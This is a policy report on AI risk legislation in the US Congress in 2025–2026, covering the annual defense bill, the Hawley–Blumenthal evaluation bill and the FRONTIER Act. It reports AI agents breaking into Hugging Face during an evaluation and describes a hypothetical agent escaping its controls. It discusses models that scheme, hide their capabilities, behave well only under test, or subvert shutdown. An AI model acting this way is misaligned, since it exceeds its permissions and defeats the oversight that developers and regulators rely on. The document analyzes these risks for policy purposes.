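# AI risk in Congress and the annual US defense bill, 2025 to 2026

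## Why do rules on AI end up in the annual defense bill?

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which the US Congress sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Congress has passed one for every fiscal year since 1962. Most of each act concerns ships, pay, bases and nuclear weapons, but the acts also contain much of the country's law on artificial intelligence. In *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, Kraus (2026) wrote that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has been through the annual defense bill. The act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, is 1,259 pages long. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in it.

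In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave advocates of rules on advanced AI a reason to look to Congress. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can withdraw it alone. A statute stays in force until Congress passes another law to change it, or until it reaches a sunset, an end date written into the text. Advocates could propose a statute as a stand-alone bill, but it would have to win committee time, floor time and, in the Senate, usually sixty votes on its own. If they put it in the defense bill instead, it could pass on the votes for the whole bill, which is must-pass, meaning that members expect to enact it whatever else happens.

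Their proposals rely on a few terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Bills often define it by the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure than ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Congress used the term in the 2026 defense act without defining it, although Kraus found that an earlier version had covered systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. For example, a weapon that kept firing after its commanders tried to call it off would be a case of loss of control, but one that selected its own targets as they planned would not.

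### The path of a provision

The process begins with the president's budget request, normally in February. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees then hold hearings and write separate bills in parallel. Each committee amends and approves its bill in a session called a markup. The chair supplies the draft, so the easiest way to get a provision into the bill is to persuade the chair to include it. Otherwise, a member has to offer an amendment and win a majority of the committee. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process notes that the Senate committee generally holds its markup behind closed doors, on a text that no senator has formally introduced. Outsiders may not see a provision until after the committee has voted.

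At this stage, the chair of another House committee can keep a provision out of the Armed Services Committee's bill by declining to sign a waiver, without holding a hearing or casting a vote on it. Each committee has its own subjects, and rules on companies that train AI models fall mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. If the defense bill covers another committee's subject, that committee can claim the right to review it, which takes time. To avoid this, Armed Services typically requires a letter from the other chair waiving that right before a member may offer the amendment. The same requirement applies to the Armed Services chair's own draft.

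The House Rules Committee proposes a "rule" listing the amendments that members may offer on the floor. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes what happened to the rule for the 2027 defense bill, which was still under negotiation in early December 2026. The rule allowed 312 amendments and would have added the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, an elections measure, to the text sent to the Senate after the House passed the bill. The House voted the rule down on June 30, 198 to 224, so the bill could not move until the majority found another way to bring it up. The House passed the bill in July, 216 to 212, with parts of a shipbuilding measure, the SHIPS Act, added on the floor, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*.

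Individual senators have more power to obstruct than individual House members. The Senate usually arranges debate and amendments by unanimous consent, so one objection can keep an amendment from a vote, and ending debate typically takes sixty votes. In June 2026 the Senate committee approved its version of the defense bill 18 to 9, but the full Senate never passed it. Democrats objected to the spending total and to the conflict with Iran, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

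The House and Senate versions of the defense bill become one text in final negotiations. In a formal conference, each chamber appoints negotiators, mostly from the Armed Services Committees, and may add members of other committees for the parts that touch their subjects. In recent years the process has often been informal. The "Big Four", meaning the chair and the senior minority member of each Armed Services Committee, settle the last disputes and attach the result to another bill already moving through Congress. For the fiscal 2025 act, they released a text on December 7, 2024, as an amendment to an unrelated bill. The House approved it four days later, and the Senate agreed to it without changes on December 18. Staff began merging the fiscal 2027 versions in September 2026, although the Senate had not passed its bill.

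An AI provision is most vulnerable at this stage. A handful of negotiators can drop it, and their colleagues then face a single vote on hundreds of pages, because neither chamber can amend a conference report. A joint explanatory statement accompanies the final text. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the NDAA describes the statement's section titled "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", which lists what each chamber had proposed and the negotiators left out. The committees' own earlier reports often direct an official to do something by a certain date. These directions are not legally binding, but agencies generally treat them as orders.

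The president then signs or vetoes the bill. A veto has seldom done more than delay it. The Congressional Research Service lists six fiscal years, from 1979 to 2021, in which the president vetoed the bill, and a defense act became law each time. In some of those years, Congress rewrote the bill to meet the president's objections. For fiscal 2021, it instead overrode Trump's veto, finishing on January 1, 2021, two days before that Congress ended. The threat of a veto can still shape the text earlier, while negotiators decide what to keep.

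### What the bill can and cannot order

In an authorization act, Congress creates programs, forbids or requires conduct, and sets conditions on the use of funds. The act does not give agencies budget authority, the legal power to commit federal money. That comes from appropriations acts, which other committees write. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a November draft for fiscal 2027, opens with "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury" and then lists amounts such as $56.05 billion for Army personnel. If Congress authorizes an office but appropriates nothing for it, the department must run it on what it already has or leave it idle. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the 2026 defense act gave the Pentagon's new committee on AGI no staff or budget of its own.

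This matters less for many AI rules, such as a ban on buying a product or a requirement to write a testing standard, because they cost little to carry out. Running the tests costs more.

Much of what Congress puts in a defense act is reporting requirements, which oblige an agency to tell Congress specified facts by a specified date. These can be quite exact. The *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*, which paid for dismantling Soviet weapons, required fifteen days' notice before the president committed any money, then a report within thirty days of the end of each quarter listing the amounts spent, the account each sum came from and the activities it supported. A report changes nothing by itself, but it gives members facts they can use to hold a hearing or write next year's provision. Agencies do miss deadlines, and CBS News reported one remedy in the 2026 defense act: Congress withheld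 a quarter of the travel money of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of strikes on alleged drug boats and several overdue reports. Basumallik and colleagues would like Congress to attach regular briefings to more of its AI provisions because the technology moves so fast, though they acknowledge that each briefing takes up staff time.

### The deadline in January 2027

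A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress expires. Its sponsors must introduce it again under a new number, and the committees start over. The 119th Congress, which opened in January 2025, ends on January 3, 2027. That deadline applies to every stand-alone AI bill from those two years and to the 2027 defense bill.

The November 2026 elections made the problem worse. Democrats won control of both chambers for the next Congress, so committee chairs will change hands, and the incoming majority has less reason to settle spending disputes before it takes over. On November 17, The Legal 500 still called enactment of the defense bill likely, but only after negotiators removed or altered some of the House's partisan provisions. It also reported that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was unsure Trump would sign a compromise. A veto in late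 December would leave almost no time for an override. The bill's contents were also unsettled. On December 3, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the Pentagon was already scheduling the launch of a new Autonomous Warfare Command that the bill might not support.

### Why other people's measures ride along

Members of Congress often use the annual defense bill to carry legislation that belongs to other committees, partly because it passes regularly, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2026 defense act, for example, includes powers for local police against drones and limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Few other bills can carry such provisions in an election year, so Basumallik and colleagues wrote in a commentary that they expected even more AI provisions in the 2027 bill than in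 the one before. People who want fewer AI rules can also use the bill, and the group expected a renewed attempt at preemption, the displacement of state AI laws by federal law.

Two older cases show how far the defense bill can carry a measure outside its usual subjects. The first is the Nunn-Lugar program, which paid to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union. Basumallik and colleagues cite it as a great success that began as an amendment to the NDAA, but an earlier attempt to put Soviet aid in the bill failed. In November 1991 Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, who chaired the two Armed Services Committees, inserted a $1 billion aid package during the final negotiations. Days later they had to take it out, though they were as well placed as any two members to force a rider through. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill* described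 opposition in both parties, from members whose constituents wanted the money spent at home, and an administration that would say only that it had "no objection".

Congress passed a smaller version later that month, in a bill about transferring tanks to NATO allies. It let the president move up to $400 million of existing Defense Department funds to the program, and only "to the extent provided in an appropriations Act". The defense bill came afterwards. The U.S. Congress' *Conference Report on the FY93 National Defense Authorization Act* (1992) has a full title on the subject, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* puts the money at $300 million to $400 million a year through fiscal 1998. The NDAA therefore renewed and enlarged a program that began in another bill, which is a less dramatic use of a must-pass bill but perhaps a more dependable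 one.

The second case concerns two Chinese telecommunications companies, Huawei and ZTE. In 2018 three Republican and four Democratic senators proposed an amendment to the fiscal 2019 defense bill. Its main provisions would have restored penalties on ZTE that the White House had lifted in a deal and barred federal agencies from buying either company's equipment, according to *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, a release from Senator Van Hollen's office. The Senate adopted the amendment, but lawmakers dropped the penalties in the final negotiations and kept the purchasing ban, as Defense Daily reported in *House, Senate Lawmakers Cut Tougher Penalties Against ZTE From NDAA*. The White House had lobbied heavily against the penalties, according to *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018). Some in Congress blamed the removal on an unfavorable cost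 estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, but one congressional source dismissed that as an excuse for Democrats who had not fought hard.

The surviving half, Section 889 of the act, covered equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese firms, and it applied well beyond the Pentagon. A law firm's client note, *Section 889 of the 2019 NDAA is Looming, Creating Compliance Challenges*, described companies that had perhaps never heard of the NDAA getting questions about their networks from customers who sold to the government. Private firms changed their suppliers to comply with a rule about what the government buys.

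### Two divides

The ZTE episode is relevant to the first of two distinctions among the AI provisions, which is between military-use rules and developer rules. Military-use rules govern how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy, test and use AI. Developer rules bind the companies that train frontier models, whoever their customers are. The Armed Services Committees have clear jurisdiction over the Pentagon's own use of AI. Developer rules require other committee chairs to agree, or at least not object, and they have more opponents outside the military. A purchasing condition falls between the two, because it is formally an instruction to the Pentagon but a company must meet it to get the contract. Its effect depends on how much the company wants the contract, and a large AI developer with millions of other customers may care less than a router manufacturer did.

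The second distinction separates safety from security and speed. Safety provisions deal with harm from the AI system itself, through error, unsuitable use or loss of control, and they typically call for testing and human oversight. Security provisions protect the system from outsiders, such as by guarding models against theft or keeping Chinese software off military networks. Speed provisions push the Pentagon to adopt AI sooner. The 2026 defense act contains all three. Congress can order a test that slows a purchase and, a few sections later, order the Pentagon to buy faster, leaving it to decide which order gets the staff. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 told the Pentagon to accept more risk for the sake of speed, and Kraus thought it might well carry out the act's testing framework with less attention to safety than the statutory text suggests.

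## What would the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on evaluating advanced AI do?

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would set up an AI testing program in the Department of Energy. Companies that build the largest models would have to take part, and they could not release a model unless they did. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it as a stand-alone bill on September 29, 2025. It would regulate developers directly, whereas a Pentagon testing requirement could be limited to the AI the Pentagon buys.

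The bill contains no safety criteria. A developer that joins the program and hands over what the department requests may release its model whatever the test results. This makes the bill weaker than some early coverage suggested. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a ban on release until a model "meets the bill's required safety criteria".

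### Which developers, and what they owe

The bill applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold that Biden's revoked order used for its reporting rule. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips would take less than twelve days. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model below the threshold. The Energy Secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, so changing the threshold would be about as hard as passing a law.

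A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The definition includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run. It has no minimum company size, and it seems to cover a firm that substantially modifies another company's open model.

These developers must participate in the program and give the department the materials it requests. Those may include the code, the training data, details of the model's design, and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post supporting the bill from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, describes this as disclosure of essentially everything before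 release. Developers owe the department no documents unless it asks for them, and the bill has no standing duty to report incidents.

The bill requires the department to "offer" testing but does not define "participate," so it is unclear whether a developer must wait for the results before releasing a model. If it must, a slow test could delay the release for months, even though no result could block it.

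A developer that released a covered model without joining the program, then joined 30 days later, would owe at least $30 million, because the minimum fine is $1 million for each day of violation. The bill sets no maximum. The duty to participate does not depend on release, so a developer that had also ignored the program for 60 days before release would owe at least $90 million. The bill also lists failing to participate and deploying without participating as separate violations, and it is unclear whether their fines add up. The fine stops once the developer has joined and handed over the materials. The developer may then keep selling the model even if the department's testers find that it deceives its operators.

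### What the program would test for

The program would mainly collect data on how likely an AI system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving the people who design or operate it. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A red team can check whether a model will help someone attack a power grid, but it would be much harder to test one model's effect on wages before its release.

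The testers must use techniques at least as strong as the jailbreaks (prompts and tricks that get a model past its safeguards) they expect in the real world. Where feasible, the department must also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind model evaluations", a phrase the bill does not explain. Each participant gets a formal report on the risks found.

The bill defines loss of control very broadly, with seven alternatives, any one of which is enough. A system qualifies if it "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", but also if it "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, the second phrase covers a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when its user asked for three. The term usually means that people cannot stop or correct the system, which the bill does not require. The department would have to separate the trivial cases from the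 serious ones itself, or its data would show loss of control in nearly every model.

The definition of superintelligence is narrower, because a system must have all three listed characteristics or be easy to modify so that it does. The characteristics are the ability to work autonomously for long stretches, the ability to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across most tasks, and the potential to change itself in ways that could "plausibly circumvent human control". Matching people is enough for the second, so the bill requires cognitive ability at about the level of AGI.

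### The plan for permanent oversight

The department would have to open the program within 90 days of enactment and send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days. If it took the full 90 days to open the program, the first recommendation would be based on at most nine months of testing.

The plan must summarize the test results, including any signs that models can copy themselves or automate AI development. It must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. It must also propose rules that keep up with more efficient training methods, which could weaken the bill's own threshold. The department would update the plan at least once a year.

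The program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", and the bill names "potential nationalization" as one of them. These options would be recommendations, and Congress would have to pass another law to act on them. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

### Two earlier proposals

Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed stronger powers two years earlier. Their September 2023 framework, which had no bill text, called for an independent body to license companies developing advanced general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants and would deny licenses to companies that did not meet its conditions.

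In December 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that would have put an AI review office in the Commerce Department. The office would have dealt only with extreme risks, meaning help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It would have reviewed the largest models before release and could have blocked any it judged too dangerous. The bill expired with that Congress a few weeks later.

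S. 2938 would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI, with less power than Romney's proposed review office. The department would look for more kinds of harm, but it could block a release only if the developer had not cooperated. Because of this limit, opponents cannot fairly call the bill a licensing system, though it requires the department to recommend licensing rules within a year.

### Should the government be the evaluator?

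Without a mandate, the developer chooses its own tests, decides which results to publish, and loses sales if a bad result delays a release. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, quotes the argument that the technology's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". A private auditor would remove part of this conflict of interest, though perhaps not all of it if the developer pays the auditor.

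Government testers also know things that private testers do not. Judging whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon requires knowing which answers are right, and most of the people who know work at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The MIRI post adds that the government would build technical skill, and set a precedent for mandatory evaluation, before an emergency required either.

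The objection about cost is partly right. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, pointed out that the bill provides no new funding. Unless Congress appropriated money, the laboratories would have to take staff from other work. Supporters can answer that the department's plan must state whether the department needs more resources, but testing would start before Congress received that plan.

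The same post called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The bill's supporters would hardly deny the second part, because one of its stated purposes is to give Congress evidence for federal oversight, but they can reply that any growth would need a further vote. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported the White House's broader complaint that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. How far that applies to S. 2938 depends mostly on what "participate" means, which the bill does not define, since paperwork is a small burden for a large developer and a long wait could be a heavy one.

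Secrecy is a more serious objection. Foreign spies would have reason to target a federal store of several companies' model weights, and S. 2938 has no clause on trade secrets. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets, and the Energy Department has long experience guarding nuclear designs. The bill lets the department request the weights but does not require it to, so it could also leave them with the company and test the model there. Congress could easily add a trade secrets clause. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* describes a narrower House bill, the ATOMIC Act, which would have the department test advanced models only for nuclear risks. That bill protects proprietary information and applies only to companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. If the results were classified, the public would still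 be unable to check the testers' work.

The Energy Department's laboratories specialize in nuclear weapons, and that expertise helps little in judging whether an AI model will deceive its operators. The bill would let the department bring in independent third parties to fill this gap. That might work, but it is not a reason for Congress to start a second testing program. The Commerce Department already has AI testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), who work with developers that agree to it.

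The hardest objection to answer is that present tests may be unable to detect loss of control at all. A tester can show that a model resists shutdown in one test, but not that it never will in some other situation, and a model that can recognize a test may behave well only while the test lasts. The bill's definition of scheming includes "hiding its true capabilities and objectives", so the department would be testing for a behavior that can defeat the tests. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose group wants audits for all frontier developers, making a related point about the newest models: "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

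Tests can miss dangers, but S. 2938 does not make a model's release depend on the results. A missed danger would leave a gap in Congress's data, rather than lead the government to approve a dangerous model as it would in a licensing system. Access to weights and training records might also help the testers find out why they missed it. This seems a good defense of a bill meant to gather information, but it is weaker if developers advertise a clean federal report as proof of safety, which the bill does not forbid.

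Some supporters think the bill acts too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, according to an investigation by the testing group METR. The ban on release would not have applied, because the bill counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the developer's custody gets access to it. The duty to participate might have applied, since it also covers developers that have not released anything. But a developer does not have to tell the department when it begins training a model or using one internally, so officials would have to know enough to ask. The MIRI author would require disclosure at both stages and add a section on superintelligence projects abroad to the permanent plan.

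### What has happened to the bill

The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day the bill was introduced, and a June 2026 copy of Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed no later action. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, prefers lighter rules. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported that he strongly supported the administration's plan to remove "red tape and onerous regulation".

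After the Hugging Face attack, the sponsors tried again by writing to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the elections, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

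By then a rival proposal had more powerful backers. Cruz was negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model's release, a power that S. 2938 does not include.

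That autumn, Hawley himself focused on liability instead. At a subcommittee hearing on September 30, 2026, he argued that AI companies should be liable for the damage their agents do, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He later sponsored a liability bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy.

Congress could plausibly have passed S. 2938 as part of the annual defense bill, because that bill also authorizes the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work. But the AI measures that lawmakers were pressing to add in the final weeks of 2026 concerned chip exports to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which did not name S. 2938 among them. On December 4 the Associated Press still listed continuous independent evaluation among the leading proposals for the next Congress. S. 2938 expires with the 119th Congress.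 If its sponsors reintroduce it, Blumenthal will be in the majority and Hawley in the minority.

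## What would the FRONTIER Act do, and why have AI safety bills stalled?

While S. 2938 waited in a Senate committee, two House members wrote a much longer bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had a graduate degree in AI and had chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force. On June 4, 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The first title of the 269-page draft would set rules for developers of frontier AI. Other parts covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training and workforce programs.

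The two sponsors argued in a joint op-ed that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called their draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) described it as a compromise "in the truest sense of the phrase, which means that everyone hates it". LawAI advised Congress not to pass the draft, but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

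The draft also covered too many subjects to move quickly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, filed as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors therefore split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee that covered its subject. In July, the Science Committee cleared the bills assigned to it, though it is unclear from Saxena's account whether that was all 11. The frontier AI rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with four other members. The six sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

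### Which companies the bill covers

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as S. 2938, more than 10^26 operations, and counts the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning. It sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years, including the revenue and spending of affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

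| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; reports of serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published risk plan, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
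| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer must meet both the spending test and the sales test to move up a tier. A company that had spent $10 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would need no risk plan, audit or verifier. A developer that kept its most capable models for its own research could therefore avoid these requirements. The spending test alone would better indicate how capable a company's models are.

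A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models that fall below the thresholds because they were trained more efficiently.

The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the bill does not require a Senate vote on the appointment. The June draft had a subtitle on CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing center, but the FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write minimum requirements for risk plans and rules for licensing verifiers.

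### Risk plans and incident reports

The risk plans cover only catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

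This definition is much narrower than the list in S. 2938, which includes damage to civil liberties and labor markets. It also excludes lawful federal government activity. If the Pentagon lawfully used a model in an operation that killed hundreds of people, the deaths would not count, so the bill almost entirely regulates developers.

The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to write a plan, called a frontier AI framework, and follow it. The plan must set out the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how the developer tests for them. It must also explain how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the weights from theft, and responds to incidents. The fine for breaking these rules would be at most $1 million per violation per day, while S. 2938 makes $1 million a day the minimum.

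Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the under secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. The term covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

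The bill does not define loss of control. The definition in S. 2938 is too broad, but without one, each developer would decide for itself what counts until the under secretary or a court settled the question. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted, even though it began in an evaluation. The bill covers unreleased models, and its exemption for deception that a developer provokes in a test does not extend to loss of control.

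### The licensed verifiers

The annual audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own plan, so a company could pass with a weak plan as long as the plan met the federal minimum. For very large developers, the bill therefore adds a review by an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the under secretary, which judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough.

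The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets it if the safeguards are adequate to ensure that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One natural reading is that this compares expected values. A 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster would then count as a $1 billion cost, and a model with $5 billion in expected benefits would pass without further safeguards. The bill does not adjust for the fact that the disaster would harm people who may have received none of the benefits. Estimates of the benefits would come mainly from the developers and their customers, and are likely to be high.

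A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. But the developer hires the verifier, and the bill does not bar the developer from paying it, so the verifier's independence would depend largely on the under secretary's conflict-of-interest rules. A verifier can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to put their doubts in writing.

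The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable argument for some protection, since few organizations would accept this work if one client's disaster could bankrupt them. But this protection is so broad that the main penalty for careless work is the possible loss of a license.

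If a verifier finds a weakness, the developer must describe what it has done or plans to do about it. The bill does not directly require the developer to adopt the recommended fix, although the under secretary's rules could specify when a fix is mandatory. Without such a rule, a company could publish an unfavorable assessment and keep selling the model.

There might also be no verifiers to hire. Very large developers would have to hire one only starting a year after the under secretary first licenses an organization with room for a client. If no organization qualified, the requirement would never take effect, and an under secretary hostile to the law could delay it by issuing licenses slowly. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence.

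### One company's year

For example, a company might have $20 billion in revenue and $40 billion in AI spending over the past three years, in a year when all of these duties apply.

In January the company renews its registration with the under secretary and pays a fee. If it is privately held, it must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years. Every three months it sends the under secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, unless the two have agreed on a different schedule.

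On March 1 the verifier sends its assessment to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The assessment identifies a weakness in how the company protects its model weights. The company has until March 15 to give the verifier a written account of its response. The verifier then has seven days to state whether that response is adequate. By March 31 the company must send the under secretary a report with the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

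The company releases a new model in May. By the day of release, it publishes a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions, and risk assessments and their results.

On a Monday morning in July, staff discover that an AI agent has escaped its controls inside the company's network. The incident report is due by Thursday morning. If the verifier concludes that its March findings no longer hold, it has seven days to file a supplemental report, which must address whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The company then has seven days to answer the verifier, and the verifier has seven more to judge that answer. The company must send both to the under secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report.

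The next regular assessment is due by September 1, and the 30-day exchange begins again. In the autumn an auditor checks whether the company has followed its plan. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the company or be paid based on its findings. The company also reviews the plan every year, and if it makes a significant change, it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

In a year without a new model or an incident, the company would make eight scheduled submissions to the under secretary: four quarterly summaries, two reports on the verifier's assessments, the audit report and the registration. That load does not seem heavy for a company of its size. The first year would be lighter, because the duties to publish a plan, hire an auditor and register begin a year after enactment, and the verifier would probably start at least six months after that.

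### The power to suspend a model

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". S. 2938 would not grant this power.

The secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most, so if both used all their time, the secretary would have five days left to replace it with a final order.

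A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

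Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose more than six weeks of sales because of a secretary's mistake before a judge looked at the evidence. But the bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except by this procedure. This would probably appeal to developers who fear improvised orders. Trahan called the existing federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", according to Whitford (2026), in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*.

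The use of this power would also depend heavily on who was secretary. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could decline to act. The secretary's required reports to Congress would cover the orders issued, but would not have to mention referrals that led to no order.

### What would happen to state laws

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.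 They could also keep laws that do not single out AI developers, which should ease some of the concerns about privacy law that Massachusetts legislators had raised with Trahan in June.

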